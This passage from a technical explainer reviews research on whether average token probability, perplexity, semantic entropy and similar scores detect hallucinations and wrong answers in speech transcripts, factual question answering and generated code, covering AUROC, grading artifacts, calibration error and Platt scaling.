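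*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) tested all three signals on 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of business calls, 858 of which people had marked as containing hallucinations. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal, combined the mean log-probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability. Its F1 was only 23.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain hallucinations) and recall (the share of transcripts containing hallucinations that get flagged).

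Flagging every transcript would give an F1 of 38% at the dataset's overall hallucination rate, so this classifier was useless as tested. But F1 depends on the cut-off, so the three signals may rank transcripts somewhat better than the classifier's F1 suggests. Jasiński and colleagues don't report the signals' AUROC, which would measure that ranking without depending on a cut-off.

Neither experiment tests the average alone. The silence check suppresses a clip only if both the average and no-speech conditions hold, so a rule that used only the average, with the same threshold, would suppress at least as many clips. The 87% is therefore an upper limit on the share of clips that would get past such a rule. But the rule would also delete real speech that is hard to hear, which is one reason to have the no-speech condition.

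The average looks better as a measure of overall transcript quality. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) averaged Whisper's mean log-probabilities over each of ten roughly hour-long recordings and exponentiated the result. This score rose almost linearly with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Ten recordings is a small sample, though, and a score for a whole hour can't locate an invented sentence.

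For words that Whisper splits into several tokens, *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that the lowest token probability was a better confidence score than the mean, sum, product or maximum. In *Pisets* (2026), a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, the minimum and the sum of the log-probabilities did equally well, and both beat the mean.

### What worked better for speech

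The best detector Jasiński and colleagues found that works without a reference transcript is a small network trained on the activations of Whisper's decoder at each step. It reached an F1 of 62% on the test set, compared with 38% for features of the text alone, such as characters per second, and 33% for a large language model given only the transcript. Adding features that compare the transcript with a correct one raised the F1 to 68%, but a deployed system has no correct transcript. The missed cases were mostly single short words such as "was".

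Other researchers changed the model instead of filtering its output. *AURA* reports that retraining three of the decoder's attention heads cut the share of city-sound clips for which the model produced text from 98% to 2%. The word error rate on clear audiobooks rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

Aparin and colleagues shifted the activations in the part of the model that processes the audio, without changing the weights. For large-v3, the share of clips that got past the silence check fell from 87% to 27%. But the character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 9% to 60%. They attribute this increase partly to the lack of Chinese speech in the training data for the tool that selects which activations to shift.

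A model can also invent less text by transcribing less of everything, including real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 17% of the room-tone clips, but recovered only 41% of the phrases actually spoken, against 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore retrained large-v3 with noise clips paired with empty transcripts and synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but its character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40.

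## How well the average detects false answers to questions

On factual questions, the average token probability tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the two sets of scores overlap a lot. Researchers mostly test it in the form of perplexity, which can rank responses somewhat differently from the arithmetic mean.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 scores on ten post-trained models and eight question sets. In most of the 80 combinations, the model answered 500 questions, and another language model graded each answer against the correct one. Perplexity had a median AUROC of 0.652, closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1).

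The table shows two of the models. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. P(True) is the probability that the model replies affirmatively when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Question set | Llama 3 8B: perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(True) | GPT-4o mini: perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.582 | 0.567 | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.597 | 0.850 |
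| Conversations about a text (CoQA) | 0.686 | 0.702 | 0.499 | 0.659 | 0.530 | 0.717 |
| Counting and sums based on a text (DROP) | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.676 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.668 | 0.525 | 0.582 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.602 |
| Google questions (NQ-Open) | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| Questions about passages (SQuAD) | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.748 | 0.602 | 0.804 |
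| Maths word problems (SVAMP) | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.562 | 0.694 | 0.560 | 0.815 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.454 | 0.622 | 0.555 | 0.737 |
| **Mean** | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.535 | 0.674 | 0.578 | 0.744 |

A result for one model is weak evidence about another. Perplexity detected Llama's false answers much better on trivia than on Google questions, but the reverse was true for GPT-4o mini.

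The newest models in the test are the three versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Perplexity's mean AUROC over the eight sets was 0.70 for the smallest version (nano), 0.66 for mini and 0.65 for the full model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a decline would make sense if the errors that remain in a stronger model are mostly made with high confidence.

### Adding the most uncertain token

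Villani and colleagues also propose a score of their own, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which combines the average with the most uncertain position in the response. It uses token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates at one position:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.45, "Canberra" 0.41 and "Melbourne" 0.14. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three candidates. If one city had 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11.

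CES needs a reference collection of responses that someone has marked as right. From the entropies of all their tokens one builds a function $\hat{F}_0(z)$, the share of tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. A new response with mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ then scores

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

A higher CES is more suspicious. If a response's mean entropy is at the 80th percentile of the reference tokens and its maximum is at the 99th, its CES is √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 0.89. If the maximum were at the 90th percentile instead, the CES would be about 0.85.

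CES had a median AUROC of 0.653, only 0.001 higher than perplexity's. Of the seven single-response scores, CES had the best AUROC in 43 of the 80 combinations and perplexity was best in 18, but CES mostly won by less than the uncertainty in each AUROC (a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.08). Its largest improvement over perplexity in any combination was 0.04. CES also had a slight advantage because Villani and colleagues built its reference function from the same responses they tested it on. A version that uses all responses as the reference, right or wrong, did equally well, so CES doesn't need marked answers.

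The main obstacle is that right and wrong answers have similar token entropies. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions was typically 0.10. If 80% of the tokens in right answers fall below some entropy, then about 70% or more of the tokens in wrong answers do too. No summary of these entropies is likely to separate right answers from wrong ones well, and short answers have few tokens to summarise.

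The most uncertain token also often isn't the one that gives the answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 500 questions in full sentences and located the token where each answer began. That token had the highest entropy in the sentence in only 20% of cases. The probability of the written token was a weak signal at every position near this point, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62.

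In the figures from Villani and colleagues, perplexity and mean token entropy have the same AUROC, to three decimal places, in all 80 combinations. Perplexity depends only on the tokens the model wrote, while entropy depends on all the candidates, so 80 such matches are very unlikely unless the same formula produced both columns. The perplexity figures may therefore be figures for mean token entropy. The two measures usually rank responses similarly, so the true values for perplexity are probably close to the reported ones.

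### How the marking method changes the result

An AUROC also depends on who or what grades the answers. Many papers grade by word overlap with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the response and the reference share in the same order. It then takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of the response's words in that series and the fraction of the reference's words in it. A common rule is to count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

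Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." One of the response's six words appears in the reference, and the reference's only word appears in the response. The harmonic mean of 1/6 and 1 is 0.29, so the rule marks a correct answer wrong. The one-word answer "Canberra" would score 1.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much the AUROC of perplexity depends on the method used to mark answers. They marked the same answers by word overlap and with GPT-4o mini as a judge, then computed the AUROC under each method.

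| Model | Question set | Marked by word overlap | Marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Google questions | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Mistral 7B | Google questions | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B | SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.843 | 0.627 |

For Mistral on Google questions, perplexity seemed a good detector under one marking method but was barely better than guessing under another. Its AUROC fell by 0.268. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but that figure divides the difference by the lower AUROC. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. It may be more accurate to say that perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. For Llama, the marking method made little difference on average.

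Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers to check the marks given by the word-overlap rule and the language model. People agreed that an answer was wrong for 40% of those the word-overlap rule marked wrong and 74% of those the language model marked wrong. Each method identified 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so word overlap would probably do better on ordinary answers.

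Word overlap favours short answers, and wrong answers in these experiments also tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues therefore tested token count alone as a score. With five examples in the prompt and a language model as judge, length had a mean AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral, higher than perplexity's 0.64. For Llama it was 0.67, well below perplexity's 0.78. Length did worse in the larger test by Villani and colleagues, with a median AUROC of 0.56.

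### A shared bias towards length

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when marking errors are harmless and when they mislead. Suppose the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula for the measured AUROC then simplifies to

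$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so comparisons between scores remain fair as long as there are enough answers.

The result changes if the score and the marking method both depend on length. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong, with one short and one long answer in each pair. A score that is higher for short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, because it contains no information about correctness. Now suppose the marking method marks the long right answer as wrong. The only answer still marked right is short, and two of the three marked wrong are long, so the measured AUROC rises to 0.83. For a score that is higher for long answers, it would fall to 0.17.

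The method used to mark answers right or wrong can especially affect results for sequence probability that isn't averaged over tokens, because every extra token lowers it. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven marking methods, on four models and four question sets. Changing only the marking method changed how the scores ranked, and sequence probability and perplexity were among those that moved most. Response length alone looked competitive as a score when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when language models marked them.

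Santilli and colleagues also had four people mark each of 450 answers. Language models used as judges agreed best with people, and their judgments depended least on response length. A version of ROUGE-L that counts only how much of the reference appears in the response is also unaffected by length, but it agreed with people less well, and listing several answers can raise a response's score. They recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the confidence score, since the two could then share errors.

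An AUROC based on word overlap is therefore hard to compare with one based on a judge. In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, the AUROC for short answers was also clearly higher with word overlap than with a judge.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Better marking of answers can't fix errors that the model makes with high probability. A high score for a false answer is easy to understand if the model has learned something false, but it is more surprising if the model can give the right answer.

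In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They counted an answer as known to the model if all six attempts matched the reference exactly, which happened for about 66% of the trivia questions and about 32% of the Google questions.

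They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some were ordinary requests for help, others were instructions to be truthful, and one described a weaker student taking a test. The models now got about 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

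One check on this classification was to add a fixed vector to the models' activations to push them towards truthful answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known trivia questions but only 5–7% on unknown ones. The difference suggests that the models held the information needed to answer the known questions.

*HACK* counts confident errors using the probability of the answer's first token, the margin between the top two candidates for that token, and semantic entropy. None of these measures is an average over the response. The threshold for each measure is the value that gives the fewest mistakes when confident answers are treated as right and the rest as wrong. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were confident, depending on the model, question set and measure. By first-token probability, the base version of Mistral was confident in 18% of its errors on trivia questions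 and 40% of its errors on Google questions.

These percentages cover only errors on questions the model knew the answer to, so they aren't shares of all hallucinations. Any imperfect score will put some errors above its threshold, but these confident errors don't look like random noise, because they recur under different introductions. On Google questions, the base Mistral model's sets of confident errors under different introductions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for same-sized random sets of its errors.

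Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used much the same method, including the first-token probability, and found that 10% to 40% of such errors were above the threshold. Their implementation finds the answer's first token by skipping opening words such as "The" and "answer". About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known trivia questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

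The average over the whole response would probably miss many of the same errors, because when "Arctic" has a probability near 1, the tokens after it are likely to as well. But the two papers don't measure this directly, and the average could be low for some of these responses because the model was uncertain about the wording elsewhere.

### When the right answer loses to a wrong one

Yeom and colleagues looked at the model's other candidates when it starts a wrong answer. High entropy at that point can mean that the model is torn between different answers, or only between different ways to write the same one. To separate these cases, they added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted wording of the right answer:

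$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p_v$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. In one of their examples, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and the accepted openings had a total of 0.50. But "Mos", which begins "Moscow", had 0.31, more than any single opening of the right answer, so greedy decoding chose it.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the model gave the openings of the right answer a total probability of at least 0.2. They tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models on trivia and Google questions. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

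| Model | Commitment failures, share of all errors | Wrong from the first token, share of all errors | Mean probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The first column can mislead. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a token that could begin the right answer and then went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer even if the model was already likely to write "Levine" next. Yeom and colleagues also marked answers by searching for a listed wording, so a correct answer in an unlisted wording could count as a commitment failure.

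The second column is better evidence that the model had the right answer available, and its figures are much smaller. In these cases, small models and base models often split the right answer's probability over several wordings, as with Saint Basil's. Large post-trained models mostly put that probability on one wording, but gave a wrong token an even higher probability.

In these failures, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the most probable opening of the right answer an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.78 in correct responses where the openings' probabilities also totalled at least 0.2. Part of this gap follows from the definition of these failures, because a wrong token must be more probable than every opening of the right answer, so none of those openings can reach 0.5.

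The last column matters most for the average. In base models, the wrong token's probability stayed near 0.3 at every size, but in post-trained models it rose with size, so mistakes of this kind are harder to spot from the written token's probability in larger post-trained models. $P_{\text{mass}}$ itself can't serve as a confidence score because computing it requires knowing the right answer.

### What more samples gain for their cost

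Semantic entropy is meant to ignore differences in wording. A separate language model groups the sampled answers that imply each other. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group gives a probability $p_c$ for each meaning, and the score is the entropy over meanings:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If 80% of the probability is on answers that name Canberra and 20% is on answers that name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.50, no matter how many ways the model phrases each answer. If all the answers name Sydney, it is 0, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. In *HACK*, semantic entropy also missed many of the errors on known questions.

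With ten samples, this method requires generating ten extra responses to score one, then comparing them. The extra computation often didn't improve detection in the tests by Villani and colleagues. Perplexity had the higher AUROC in 52 of the 80 combinations, including all eight for GPT-4o mini. Kernel language entropy, which replaces the groups with degrees of similarity, beat perplexity in 45 of the 80, though their median AUROCs were about the same. The method with the highest median, 0.665, uses numerical representations of the sampled answers, and its median was only 0.013 above perplexity's.

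Janiak and colleagues found larger gains from semantic entropy where perplexity was weak. With a language model as judge and no examples in the prompt, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.57 for perplexity. For Llama the scores were 0.76 and 0.73, and with five examples in the prompt perplexity scored slightly higher. Villani and colleagues tested the same Mistral model with five examples and found semantic entropy ahead by 0.04 on Google questions and 0.02 on trivia, but behind by 0.05 on SQuAD. Whether sampling is worth the extra computation may therefore depend on the prompt, perhaps because examples make the model's answers shorter and more uniform.

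P(True) can take much less computation, since its basic form needs only one more pass through the model. Whether it works depends heavily on the model. It beat perplexity in 23 of the 32 combinations with OpenAI's models, but in only 4 of the 48 with open models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. With GPT-4o mini, it beat perplexity on seven of the eight question sets, by as much as 0.16. Villani and colleagues describe it as a single extra question, but also list it among the methods that used the ten sampled answers, so it may have taken more computation in their test.

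Perplexity and P(True) both require token probabilities, which many newer commercial models don't return. Discrete semantic entropy doesn't need them because it uses the share of samples in each group instead of their probabilities. On GPT-4o mini, it did better than ordinary semantic entropy on all eight question sets but beat perplexity on only one.

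## Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right

An average token probability of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and the size of the gap depends mostly on how hard the task is. Code is useful for checking this because tests can show whether a program works without anyone judging the wording. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) computed the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities for code from three models. Only 52% of the line completions with an average above 0.9 passed their tests. In one example, GPT-3.5 completed a function that clears jobs with a given tag. Its line averaged 0.91 but contained a known bug.

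The other two models were Codex and CodeGen2. All three are several generations old by late 2026, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. The models ran at a temperature of 0 on five sets of tasks. In the first, they filled in missing lines in functions from open-source Python projects. For HumanEval and MBPP, they wrote whole short functions to fit a description, and for Defects4J and ManySStuBs4J, they fixed one-line bugs. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so a fix counted as correct only if it matched the human one exactly.

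### Similar scores at very different accuracies

The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, with no adjustment to the scores.

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Whole functions (HumanEval) | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Whole functions (MBPP) | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Bug fixes (Defects4J) | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
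| Bug fixes (ManySStuBs4J) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The overall mean score can't differ from the overall accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfident and underconfident bins don't cancel out in the ECE. The highest possible mean score is therefore the accuracy plus the ECE.

Where the ECE is large, the true means are probably close to these limits. On Defects4J, for instance, scoring every fix 0.92 would produce a Brier score of 0.69, close to the reported 0.68.

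Accuracy ranges from 19% to 72% across the five sets, but the limits on the mean score range only from 0.79 to 0.92. GPT-3.5's average token probability looks fairly well calibrated on MBPP mainly because the model solves most of those problems. It looks very poorly calibrated on Defects4J because the model gets most of those fixes wrong, yet their scores are similar.

The three models' results on the same MBPP problems support this. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of them, and its average token probability had an ECE of 0.14. Codex solved 62%, with an ECE of 0.19, and CodeGen2 solved 29%, with an ECE of 0.61. Their mean scores could have been at most 0.86, 0.81 and 0.90 (accuracy plus ECE), so CodeGen2, the weakest model, may have had the highest scores.

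Ranking GPT-3.5's answers by the average also worked worst on MBPP, the set with the lowest ECE, and best on line completion, where the ECE was 0.46.

Newer models show the same pattern. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on code in three languages, using the length-normalised likelihood. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean score | AUROC |
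|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Java | 0.53 | 0.435 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| SQL | 0.45 | 0.521 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Python programs that scored about 0.9 were correct about 90% of the time. But the score did little to separate working programs from broken ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. Its Brier score was 0.078, only slightly better than the 0.082 from giving every program a score of 0.91.

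A company that checked calibration only on these Python problems might conclude that it could trust the score. If it then used the same model to write database queries like those in the SQL test, more than half of the queries would be wrong, even though their average score would be at least as high as on the Python problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an even larger ECE on SQL, 0.714, because only 24% of its queries were right.

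### Ranking and calibration can disagree

Two scores can rank answers about equally well but have very different calibration errors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on answers that models gave without writing out any reasoning. The table shows two of the scores for two small Llama models answering trivia questions. Perplexity has no upper limit, so computing its expected calibration error (ECE) requires first converting it to a number between 0 and 1.

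| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

For the 1B model, perplexity has more than twice the calibration error of sequence probability, although the two have nearly the same AUROC. For the 3B model, sequence probability has the larger calibration error.

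The reason seems to be that sequence probability was far too low for both models and perplexity far too high. If a score is close to 0 for every answer, its ECE and Brier score are both close to the accuracy. The two measures are almost identical for sequence probability in both models, which fits scores near 0 and accuracies of about 29% for the smaller model and 52% for the larger one. Adding these accuracies to the ECE of perplexity gives a mean score of at most 0.93 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger one. The higher accuracy of the larger model was therefore further from sequence probability and closer to perplexity, although neither score had become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

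The score with the lower ECE can be worse at separating correct responses from incorrect ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, Bouchard and colleagues report an ECE of 0.82 for the minimum token probability and 0.015 for the length-normalised likelihood, but the minimum had an AUROC of 0.76 and the length-normalised likelihood only 0.58. The minimum is usually low in long responses, even correct ones. A calibration rule can correct these low values, but it can't make the length-normalised likelihood rank the programs better.

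They also tested functional entropy, which samples ten more programs and groups those that another model judges to do the same thing. Converted to a confidence score, it had an ECE of 0.15 on the same Python problems, ten times that of the length-normalised likelihood, but an AUROC of 0.83. On SQL, it was better than the likelihood on both measures, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.75.

### Fitting a curve from score to accuracy

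Platt scaling is a common way to correct a score's calibration. It takes answers that someone has marked right or wrong and fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the chance of being right. Spiess and colleagues fit the curve to the logarithm of the score $s$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(a \ln s + b)\bigr)}$$

Logistic regression fits the curve by choosing the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed marks most probable. Suppose it gives $a = 8$ and $b = 0.85$. A score of 0.98 then becomes 0.67, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.28. Raw scores that looked similarly confident now correspond to quite different estimated chances of being right. As long as $a$ is positive, the curve only stretches or squeezes the scale, so AUROC doesn't change.

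More flexible curves need more data. Some tasks had only a few hundred marked answers, so Spiess and colleagues expected such curves to fit chance patterns in the sample. They also fitted each curve to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every answer had been used for testing.

To judge the result, they used the skill score, which compares a score's Brier score with that of a constant. If the overall accuracy is $r$, giving every answer a score of $r$ produces a Brier score of $r(1-r)$. The skill score is the fraction of this error that the confidence score removes:

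$$\text{Skill} = \frac{r(1-r) - \text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

A perfect score has a skill of 1, and a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has a skill of 0. A negative skill means the score is worse than that constant. In the earlier table of five invented responses, score B is that constant, so its skill is 0. Score C has a skill of 0.39. Score A, which ranked the responses perfectly but was far too high, has a skill of −1.12.

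Small positive values can still be useful. According to Spiess and colleagues, Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its predictions of World Cup football matches.

On line completion, GPT-3.5's average token probability had a skill score of −0.87 before scaling. Platt scaling raised the score to 0.08 and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.46 to 0.04. The table shows the skill scores of average token probability after scaling for all three models. It leaves out CodeGen2's bug fixes because fewer than 1% of them were right.

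| Task | GPT-3.5 | Codex | CodeGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Whole functions (HumanEval) | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Whole functions (MBPP) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Bug fixes (Defects4J) | −0.03 | −0.02 | – |
| Bug fixes (ManySStuBs4J) | 0.02 | 0.05 | – |

The gain on line completion was consistent across the models. On whole functions, the average was useful for Codex but had no skill for GPT-3.5. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which gave slightly but consistently better Brier and skill scores.

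### When every score collapses to the base rate

Platt scaling can produce a very low ECE without making the score more useful. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the best value for $a$ is about 0, so the curve is flat and every answer gets the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. On MBPP, every program by GPT-3.5 would then get a score of about 0.72. Like score B in the earlier table, this score would have an ECE close to 0 but couldn't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

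Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", and because of it they leave out the ECE of any scaled score with a skill below 0.05. Across all the scores they tested, scaling lowered the mean ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Among those that still distinguished between answers after scaling, with a skill of at least 0.05, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05. A developer who reads that a score has an ECE of 0.03 after scaling also needs its skill or AUROC to tell whether it still distinguishes between answers.

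Stated confidence collapsed in this way on line completion. When GPT-3.5 was asked for the probability that its own line was correct, the probabilities it gave had an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.42. After scaling, their skill was zero. Before scaling, the stated probabilities had a slightly lower ECE than the average token probability on four of the five sets of tasks, but they ranked the answers worse on four of the five.

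### A curve fitted on one task can fail on another

The curve depends on the task used to fit it. Spiess and colleagues fitted one to GPT-3.5's sequence probabilities on line completion and applied it to the two sets of whole functions. Its mean skill was −1.28 and its mean ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.12 and 0.08 for curves fitted on those sets.

Length probably explains much of this failure. A function has many more tokens than a line, so its sequence probability is much lower. On MBPP, the unadjusted sequence probability had an ECE of 0.71 and the accuracy was 0.72, as would happen if the scores were near 0. A curve fitted to single lines maps such low scores to a very small chance of being right, although most of the functions were right.

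Averaging reduces the effect of length, but similar averages can still go with very different accuracies. GPT-3.5's averages were probably around 0.9 on both sets of bug fixes and not much lower on MBPP, while its accuracy was about 20% on the bug fixes and 72% on MBPP. A single curve that maps scores to probabilities can't fit both results without extra information about the task.

A fitted curve transferred better between similar tasks. Spiess and colleagues also scored GPT-3.5's code with a version of P(True), which uses the model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct. They fitted a curve to this score on HumanEval and applied it to MBPP, then did the reverse. The mean skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Both benchmarks consist of short function-writing tasks, and GPT-3.5 was right about equally often on each.

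Fitting the scaling also requires enough marked answers. In resampling tests, it could take more than 64 of them before scaling gave a positive skill and a lower expected calibration error (ECE), and the results kept improving as the number rose into the hundreds.

Marked answers can also improve confidence scores when they are included in the prompt. Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five earlier line completions, each marked as right or wrong, and then asked it whether a new completion was correct. The scaled score had no skill when the five examples were random, but it had a skill of 0.15 when they were the most similar ones, found by a standard text search method. That is nearly twice the skill of the average token probability. This method needs an extra model call for every completion and a large collection of marked completions to search.

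### What calibrated token probabilities predict

Token probabilities can be well calibrated for predicting the next token in existing text, which is different from predicting whether a response is right. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex's token probabilities were close to the share of tokens that matched the real code, over the whole range of probabilities.

The average token probability estimates the fraction of tokens that match what a programmer would have written, not the chance that the response is right. If a line of code has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9, and we would expect about 18 tokens to match. The chance that all 20 match is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Neither number is the chance that the code works, since a line can differ from the programmer's and still work, or differ by one token and fail.

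Spiess and colleagues judged line completions in two ways: by whether they passed their tests and by whether they were identical to the original line. After scaling, average token probability was much better at predicting exact matches than passed tests. Its skill for GPT-3.5 was 0.31 on exact matches and 0.08 on passed tests. The figures were 0.34 and 0.09 for Codex, and 0.30 and 0.07 for CodeGen2. Sequence probability predicted exact matches even better, with a skill of 0.38 to 0.43.

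The average token probability predicted whether the model's line matched the programmer's about four times as well as it predicted whether the model's line worked.

### How text prediction can produce calibration over meanings

The average is badly calibrated, but a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when added up over every way of expressing the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by asking a model each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouping the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers name Canberra in some form, its confidence in Canberra is 0.70. The model is calibrated over meanings if the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with this confidence, and likewise at other levels.

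Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and maths problems, using open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a single sentence. Models with less than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its sampled answers also disagree more often.

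This is surprising, because pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by asking what would happen if a base model were miscalibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer a total probability of 0.70, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting only the choice between the favourite answer and everything else, the average training penalty is

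$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probability of every wording of its favourite answer so that they added up to 0.60, the penalty would fall to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

An easy adjustment would therefore improve a miscalibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty on the questions. They assume that pretraining makes the improvements that are easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, since developers train these models for a long time to reduce this penalty, but it isn't proved.

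How easy the adjustment is to learn depends on the answer. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make "Canberra" less likely as the final answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens it writes, starting with the first, which might be "Canberra", "It's" or "The". To adjust these probabilities correctly, the model has to be able to predict, from the question alone, how often it will end up with each answer. A model can realistically do this for a capital city, because it doesn't need to work anything out as it writes.

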